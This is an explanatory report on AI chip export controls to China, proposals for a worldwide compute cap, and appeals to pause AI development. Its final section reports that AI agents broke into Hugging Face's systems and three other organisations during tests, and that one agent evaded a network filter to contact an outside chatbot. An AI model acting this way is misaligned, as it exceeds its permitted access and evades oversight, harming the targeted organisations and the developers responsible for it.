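Policy on sales to China changed direction several times. When the Commerce Department stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Brookings. The department allowed sales again in July, but Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security, and Nvidia stopped making it. In November the White House blocked the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. A month later President Trump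 approved sales of the H200, the best chip of the preceding Hopper generation.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reported that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. IFP estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the resulting rule could allow up to a million chips to be exported. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

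Renting AI chips abroad remained open to Chinese companies for longer than other routes. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention selling that entity computing time. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company.

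BIS maintains that the 2023 wording covered rental all along, but it had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. It had also asked Congress for a law to restrict remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for all of the new rule.

### How much compute China has

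Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. It first counted the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege went missing on the way to legitimate customers, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. Epoch AI reduced the total to account for claims that might be false or overstated, then raised it to about 530,000 to account for undetected smuggling.

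Epoch AI also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Its combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The weakest number in the calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides a check that does not depend on indictments by comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The gap does not show which chips were involved, but it makes a very small smuggling trade implausible.

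Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. That would give China roughly 9 per cent of the world total, or about 6 per cent without the smuggled chips. Neither share includes machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Renting chips may well matter more than smuggling them. CSIS expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia alone by 2027. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of those, they would have more computing power than Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in total. That share is only an illustration, because customers who rent through intermediaries are hard to count.

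In November 2026 a research group called UnemploymentLabs found traces in six Chinese open-weight models that matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never let Nvidia sell to China. The models, all released since April 2026, include DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Before training starts, a program fills a model's weights with pseudo-random numbers in a pattern that depends on how many processor cores share the job, and traces of this pattern survive training. The group also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that the results matched the disclosures every time.

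The matches suggest that the strongest Chinese open models still depend on American hardware, but they do not show that anyone broke the law. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), UnemploymentLabs could not tell where the chips were or how the developers got access to them, and renting Blackwells abroad appeared to be legal.

China's own chips have not filled the gap. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60 per cent of an H100's performance, and a shortage of advanced memory limits how many Huawei can finish. Estimates of Huawei's output for 2026 average around 390,000 H200-equivalents, and an H200 calculates no faster than an H100. Broadcom, which supplies Google with AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

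### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 chips

The best-known case against the controls is a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published the weights of V3 in December 2024 and released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, judged R1's reasoning on par with that of OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the 2022 rule. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the engineers coped. Each fragment of text passed through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights, which saved most of the arithmetic. The engineers did much of the remaining arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to process than the usual 16-bit ones. They also wrote software that let the chips exchange data while calculating, so the slow connections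 delayed them less.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Newspapers compared this figure with the budgets of American companies, but it covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. At the roughly $25,000 per H100 implied by CSIS's figures, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an early R1 model, whose cost DeepSeek did not give.

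The experiments that precede a final training run can use a lot of computing. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mentions that its developers tried four values for one setting in a stage of fine-tuning, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, or about 37,000 chip-hours in total. DeepSeek reported 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, presumably because it did not count earlier trials.

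The low cost of V3 was a real achievement, but DeepSeek trained it on H800s, American chips that were legal to export to China until BIS closed the gap in October 2023. V3 is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese developers would fare under a ban that cut off such chips.

Chinese executives complain of a shortage. In June 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute noted that leaders at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent had publicly called access to advanced chips the main limit on their AI ambitions. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". These companies have reason to want the controls lifted, but their purchases also showed a shortage. When DeepSeek's models became popular, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run them, so cheaper training had increased Chinese companies' demand for chips.

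### Did the controls work?

In July 2026, Graylin and Rosenwasser argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the controls had backfired. After more than three years of restrictions, Chinese developers were closer to the frontier than before. The restrictions may have pushed them to build cheaper systems and release the weights for free. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that developers can make up for scarce chips with better algorithms, citing DeepSeek as an example.

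Feith draws the opposite lesson. China has less compute than the United States and its allies, and its compute is of lower quality, so chips remain its chokepoint. He thinks the problem is that American policy and enforcement have drifted. On this reading, the controls came late and let many chips through, but the chips they did block partly explain why American companies still lead.

The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence for either side. OpenRouter's users can pick the cheapest model that will do the job, so Chinese models could get most of the traffic while remaining months behind the best American ones. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, but acknowledges that downloads do not by themselves lead to products or revenue. These numbers show how widely Chinese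 models have spread, but not whether those models would have been better with more chips.

The claim that denial created a self-sufficient Chinese industry also fits badly with the Blackwell traces. Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument is stronger for chipmaking. After Washington approved the H200, Beijing discouraged purchases to protect demand for Chinese chips, even though those were worse. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) likewise finds that H200 sales relieve a short-term shortage without changing China's push for its own chips. Repeated interruptions in foreign supply give a government good reason to want a domestic one. But developers in every country have been making training cheaper, and nobody has shown that Chinese developers did so faster because of the ban.

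Feith's side also has to explain why China's best models trail by only a few months. If China has about 9 per cent of the world's compute, they should perhaps be further behind. Distillation and published methods can explain some of the difference, as can rented chips, which the 9 per cent figure excludes. How much each contributes is unknown.

Better evidence could settle part of this. Researchers could compare how much compute Chinese and other developers needed to reach the same test scores before and after the controls. If the controls made Chinese developers more efficient, their compute requirements should have started to fall faster than everyone else's. The November 2026 rule may provide another test, if BIS enforces it and Chinese developers lose most of their rented Blackwells. If their models then fall further behind over the next year or two, their progress depended on compute.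 If the gap stays the same, Graylin and Rosenwasser will look right. Researchers would also have to measure access to chips, because the test would not work if customers simply turned to smugglers.

The second reading currently seems more likely, at least for the largest training runs, because companies that pay smugglers and rent chips elsewhere in Asia are presumably short of computing power. But the effect may be small.

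The formula from the first section gives a rough idea. Epoch AI puts the resale price of smuggled chips at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the whole cost of training rose by that factor and the cost of a fixed capability fell 4.2-fold a year, the delay would be

ln 1.5 / ln 4.2 ≈ 0.28 years, or about 3.4 months

ln 2 / ln 4.2 ≈ 0.48 years, or about 5.8 months

With costs falling 8.5-fold a year, the delay would be between 2.3 and 3.9 months. It would be close to zero for a company that could rent the same chips in Malaysia at the ordinary price. It could be much longer for a company that wanted 100,000 Blackwell chips in one building, because smugglers may be unable to deliver that many at any price, and the formula doesn't account for this.

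The controls also hurt governments and companies outside China. Allied governments could not plan around rules that changed every few months, as Chatham House complains, and the diffusion rule offended countries such as Poland that had strongly supported American security policy. Nvidia lost sales worth billions of dollars. In China, scientists and hospitals with no military connection also lost access to better chips.

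### Slowing China and stopping diffusion

The controls were never really meant to stop capable models from spreading. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stricter enforcement against China, but it also supported open-weight models and exports of complete AI systems to allies. These policies are reasonably consistent if the purpose is to keep China behind, but not if it is to keep the technology scarce.

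Chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights it already has. R1's licence let anyone use it, so a programmer in a country under American embargo could download it as easily as one in California. The controls also did not hinder Meta, which was publishing its Llama models throughout this period.

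The supply of chips limits how much people can use a downloaded model. A single user may need only a few chips, but a company serving millions of people needs many thousands, and CSIS expected China to remain short of compute for this purpose even after DeepSeek's success. A shortage can matter for an army or a national economy, but it does much less to stop one person from asking a model for dangerous information.

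### Could an earlier ban have stopped GPT-3?

An American export ban before 2022 would very probably not have kept models like GPT-3 from spreading, given the chips available at the time.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, a chip that went on sale in 2017. The V100 scores 2,000 on the scale that BIS adopted in October 2022, well below the limit of 4,800. If Washington had introduced the same rule in 2020, it would have restricted exports of the new A100 but not the V100.

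A stricter rule could have covered the V100, but a developer didn't need many of them. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. If each V100 ran at a quarter of its rated speed, about 1,300 of them could have trained it in three months. By then, Nvidia had been selling V100s to universities, cloud companies and banks for years, and a ban would not have recovered the chips already sold.

Export controls would also have had to cover more countries than China. The developers who came close to matching GPT-3 by 2022 worked in Britain, the United States, France, South Korea and Israel as well as China. A ban on exports to China might have delayed Inspur's 2021 model, but it would not have stopped BigScience, which trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it a few months before the first controls began.

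Training GPT-3 is now so small a task that the newest controls would barely restrict it. A Chinese company can rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s from a foreign data centre without reaching the limit in the November 2026 rule. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips could perform all of GPT-3's training in about 12 days. To stop GPT-3's imitators in 2020, the US government would have had to ration V100s to American, British and French laboratories as well as Chinese ones, and to begin before anyone had seen what GPT-3 could do.

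## Proposals to cap computing hardware for everyone

A cap on compute that applied to every country and company would close the main gaps in the American export controls. No government has adopted one, but several authors have worked out how it might operate. Most of them fear that superhuman AI could escape human control.

### How a worldwide cap would work

Most of the proposals begin with a limit on the number of operations anyone may use to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that sets the limit at 10^24 operations and requires states to regulate every model above 10^21. Delegates would meet at least once a year to review the limit, because better algorithms let people build equally dangerous models with less compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The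 draft bans possession and use of models above the limit as well as their development, so it would have outlawed a product already on sale.

A cap is of little use unless inspectors know where the chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition that located existing AI chips, moved them into monitored data centres and tracked new ones from the factory. Inspectors with physical access to the chips would check whether they were training new models or only running existing ones, which would stay legal. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10^22 operations and could not exceed 10^24. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. It could impose sanctions on states that refused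 to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

Outside the monitored sites, nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is so low because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need only a month.

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, relies more on the chips themselves. His plan has four steps:

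1. The US government asks companies to stop training runs above a chosen limit.
2. Within about a year, developers must register any run above a hundredth of that limit. Large clusters of chips must regularly ask a remote "custodian", such as the manufacturer, for permission to continue.
3. The United States, China and other chipmaking countries extend the system by treaty and create a United Nations agency to oversee it.
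4. The chips report directly to the agency, which can refuse permission to any cluster that exceeds the agreed limit.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most explicit comparison with nuclear material, urging governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each recipient, and even trusted buyers would have to report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres and monitor them through tamper-evident cameras, and owners would have to prove that they had scrapped their old chips. A chip could also check its own location and shut down if someone had moved it to the wrong country. These measures are meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, not to cap hardware for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to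 sabotage dangerous projects.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling. These four are the plan by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button*, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others), and *Keep the Future Human*, the later version of Aguirre's plan. The table adds Miotti's draft treaty and converts limits on speed into approximate numbers of H100s.

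| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight begins at | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 operations | 10^21 operations | States report large concentrations |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 H100s outside monitored sites |
| *Building the Pause Button*, 2025 | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
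| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and training Stable Diffusion took about 5 × 10^22. Both models would have been legal under every one of these ceilings, though the two strictest plans would have required oversight. The ceilings of 10^27 would allow models trained with 50 times as much compute as GPT-4. Governments would have needed a much lower limit than any on this list to prevent the text and image generators that spread between 2020 and 2022.

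A fixed limit would also become less restrictive as algorithms improved, but not as chips became cheaper, because it is set in operations rather than money. Training GPT-4 took 20 times the limit of 10^24 operations. If the compute needed for equal performance fell by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could legally match GPT-4 after about 2.7 years (ln 20 / ln 3). If it fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, this would take 7.4 years.

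### Finding the chips that nobody declares

Monitoring declared chips is the easier part of enforcement. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would fail first at finding undeclared chips that people already own.

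Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large facilities it had located contained only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten start from these figures and think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those could fill about 62,500 clusters of 16 chips, which would be small enough to be legal under the strictest plan, or a few very large illegal clusters.

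Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images make undeclared data centres easy to detect, which is reasonable for large ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 H100s or more.

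A thousand hidden H100s could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to police, since the same chips would need about 80 years to reach it.

### What researchers could discover under a cap

Caps might slow the invention of better algorithms as well as the training of large models, because researchers need compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the size of this effect. It lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

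For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s. Nine innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed hundreds of chips at once.

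Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, would have excluded only about half of them, as would a cap of 8 H100s. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The count gives every innovation equal weight, which probably makes the caps look weaker than they are. According to the catalogue, DeepMind's more efficient training method of 2022, DeepSeek's design that uses only some of a model's weights at a time, and a technique for training with 8-bit numbers each took more than 10^23 operations, which would have exceeded the GPT-2 cap. DeepSeek relied on the last two to train V3 cheaply. Imposing both caps would also have excluded more innovations than either one alone. At least six that fit under the GPT-2 cap needed more than 8 H100s,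 and most of these were methods for spreading a training run over many chips.

Other omissions make it hard to say whether the true effect would be larger or smaller. Barnett counted only published experiments, so failed attempts are missing. He also left out closed models and the later stages of training. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would presumably have designed smaller experiments, and the amount used in the published experiments isn't the minimum they needed.

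Discovering a technique takes far less compute than training a capable model with it. Training GPT-3 took about 7,500 times as many operations as the experiments in the transformer paper. Under a cap at GPT-2's compute, researchers could have invented the transformer and many of its refinements, but nobody could legally have trained GPT-3, which took more than a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2. Barnett's result is therefore good evidence that researchers could still develop many ideas under a cap, but it is no evidence that they could train large models.

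Those ideas would still weaken the cap over time. They would also be ready to use as soon as a country broke the agreement or governments lifted it, and the first large model trained afterwards might be much better than the last one trained before the cap. A cap may restrain research more in future, because the compute used in published experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to take about 10^24 operations.

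### The closing window

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that if governments wait to impose a cap until the danger is obvious, it may be too late. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

One concern is that more chips reach small buyers and countries that might refuse inspection every year. States that expect a ban could stockpile chips beforehand, and even an honest government might struggle to prove that its military bases contained no chips. Barnett wants governments to require new chips to report their location at all times, and to encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy chips.

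Distributed training would make small clusters more dangerous. If a hundred sites each had 16 H100s, just within the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 operations in about 18 days. In practice, slow connections between the sites would delay them, but researchers keep finding ways to exchange less data. Governments could lower the limit, restrict the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure would make the system more intrusive, and a skilled operator might disguise the traffic.

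The third concern is AI that does AI research. Monitoring human researchers achieves little if a model can do their work. A limit on training also would not cover running such a model, which would be enough to improve algorithms. Barnett therefore wants restraint to begin before anyone builds such a model.

The argument is convincing about the direction of change but much less so about the timing. Barnett says that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. Most computing power is still in fairly few large data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip production to remain concentrated for years. If the opportunity to act is disappearing quickly, the likelier causes are better algorithms and automated research, and registering chips would not stop either. Registration would still have some value as a precaution, since governments can't inspect hardware they have lost track of.

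### How far chips resemble uranium

Violations are harder to detect with chips than with uranium in one important respect. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, against about 90 per cent for a typical bomb, and inspectors can measure the difference. An H100 used to train a forbidden model is physically identical to one used to answer customers' questions, so inspectors have to know what it is computing. But manufacturers can design chips, unlike uranium, to report their location or disable themselves.

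Computing also has far more civilian uses than enriched uranium, which few people outside the nuclear industry, medicine and research need. Almost any company may have a use for computing, and so do scientists, film studios and people who play video games. Aguirre calculated in 2024 that a top gaming card would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations, so a cap at that level would not affect gamers. He expected scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining to be the most affected. He also estimated that within about a decade a gaming card might exceed one of the speed limits he was considering.

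Existing stocks are a problem for both uranium and AI chips, but governments own most weapons-grade uranium, while private companies own most AI chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons. A universal compute cap would also bind the leaders in AI, so it is more like the later START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals. Barnett points out that the two countries accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust, so a similar agreement on chips isn't absurd.

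The comparison with uranium fails most badly on the amount required. Physics sets a fixed minimum for the uranium in a bomb, while the compute needed for a given level of performance falls severalfold every few years. Each new bomb also needs more uranium, but a single violation of a compute cap could produce a model that thousands of people then download. Chip inspectors would therefore have to be more successful than uranium inspectors to achieve the same protection.

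### Could governments have agreed in time?

In June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, a cap on computing hardware could still have prevented GPT-2 and the models that followed. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands controlled most of the supply chain, though China, Japan and the rest of Europe would also have had to accept the limit. None of these governments had a reason to agree, because the paper was mainly about translation and no chatbot yet existed that could have alarmed them.

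The burden on ordinary users would also have been greatest then, because gaming cards and AI chips were so similar. A P100 performed about 10.6 trillion operations a second, roughly the same as Nvidia's best gaming card. About 15 of those cards, running for a year at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could have performed as many operations as it took to train GPT-2. A cap strict enough to prevent GPT-2, which turned out to do little harm, would have meant registering the equipment of gamers, animators, cryptocurrency miners and university laboratories.

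In the summer of 2020, a ceiling of 10^23 operations per training run would have ruled out GPT-3 but allowed GPT-2. At least the six countries whose developers came close to matching GPT-3 by 2022 would have had to agree to it. But even Google and DeepMind had not yet realised how useful such models were, and governments were busy with the Covid-19 pandemic. Summit, then the fastest American supercomputer, had more than 27,000 V100 chips, enough to train GPT-3 in about four days, and scientists were using it to search for Covid-19 drugs. To let that work continue under a ceiling, governments would have had to check what the machine was running, and they had no agreed method for doing so.

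Opinion had changed by 2023. Leading scientists and heads of AI companies warned publicly of catastrophe, and the UN Secretary-General supported an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That October, the US government ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It was also tightening its chip controls against China, although a worldwide cap would have required China's cooperation. Two years later, Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for a cap still did not exist.

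A cap would have had little effect on gamers by then, because AI chips had become far more powerful than gaming cards. Society would mainly have lost better general-purpose models. Aguirre thinks it could have had most of the benefits without them, and notes that DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful capabilities, perhaps for decades.

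If states had enforced a ceiling of 10^24 operations on training from 2023, they would probably have delayed models better than GPT-4 by several years. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times that much. But the ceiling would have allowed the largest version of LLaMA, which has 65 billion weights and took only about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The smaller versions took less still, and people had been sharing the weights of every version since March 2023.

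## Appeals to developers to stop or slow down

Anyone can appeal to developers to stop or slow down without waiting for governments to agree on a cap on compute and inspectors to enforce it. An appeal needs only the consent of the people doing the work. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with DNA, and as far as anyone knows they all did.

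### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One possible next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that step.

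Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier way of splicing genes, and several groups planned to use it. Berg and ten other scientists responded in July 1974 with a letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they had no evidence of actual harm and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

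Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg and Singer (1995) agree in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, but they are not neutral witnesses because they helped to organise the effort. The letter also made no provision for inspections. Still, Grace (2015) reaches the same conclusion in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI.

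In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They decided that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out precautions ranging from lab coats and a ban on eating to airlocks and compulsory showers. A few experiments remained off limits, including the cloning of toxin genes. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against the organisers' statement, and so did Cohen.

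The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. For some experiments, the guidelines required a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH applied the rules to its own laboratories and to everyone it funded, and sent them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later required the same of researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Congress debated several bills but passed none.

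The halt lasted seven months and did little direct damage, though Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, describes another five years of angry hearings and lawsuits. The danger also turned out to be small. Berg and Singer could point to millions of experiments over twenty years without any documented harm to public health, and by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated.

### Why biologists complied

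Berg's field was small enough for him to choose the Asilomar guest list personally. Similarly, only a handful of companies could have trained a model better than GPT-4 in early 2023, and their leaders could have met in one room. But far more people could adapt a smaller model or publish a copy of one.

Money made a larger difference, because the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and a biologist who ignored its wishes risked losing the laboratory's funding. The companies that build large generative models depend on investors and customers, who mostly pay them to go faster. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that his own method would work again on issues "beset with economic self-interest". He was thinking of stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops, but the description fits AI at least as well.

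Gene splicing raised commercial hopes too, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the tension between business and safety back to the first cloning experiments. But useful products began to appear steadily only in the mid-1980s, so nobody lost customers because of the seven-month pause that began in 1974. By contrast, OpenAI was selling subscriptions to GPT-4 from the day it announced the model.

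Scientific publishing also helped the moratorium hold. Biologists earn credit for a discovery by explaining it in enough detail for others to check, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to reveal that in print to get the credit. In 1976 Fredrickson planned to ask journals to have authors describe their safety precautions. By 2023 OpenAI was disclosing almost nothing about how it trained its models, so a rival that had agreed to stop could not have learned from OpenAI's papers whether OpenAI had stopped.

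Finally, the request was narrow and temporary. Biologists could continue most of their research, and they knew that a meeting would soon review the rest. The NIH had the authority to turn the meeting's conclusions into rules. No agency had comparable authority over AI companies in 2023.

### Six months in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

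More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Two months later, all three signed a one-sentence statement that warned AI might cause human extinction but did not ask them to stop anything.

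No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it hoped would overtake GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 for free. Musk, who had registered a new AI company shortly before the letter appeared, announced it as xAI the same month.

OpenAI came closest to doing what the signatories wanted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and he didn't present OpenAI's schedule as a response to it. Almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so six months without a successor was not unusual.

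Even full compliance with the letter would have done little to slow the spread of existing capabilities. The signatories asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so any company could have spent the six months trying to match it. The letter did not apply to people who were sharing LLaMA or training it further. A pause at the frontier would have given other developers time to catch up, and the gap between the best model and the ones available to everybody would probably have narrowed. The signatories were worried about what the next generation of models might do and did not ask anyone to keep existing capabilities scarce, so the letter is a poor test of whether such an appeal could have worked.

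### What stopped training in 2026

Three days before the six months ran out, Anthropic adopted a policy that included a promise to pause training if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Leading developers are often only months apart, so this exception could easily apply most of the time.

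Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. The table lists the halts that followed. The details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

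| Developer | What it halted | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests by outsiders, and riskier training tasks for several weeks | The three breaches |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent evaded a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot |
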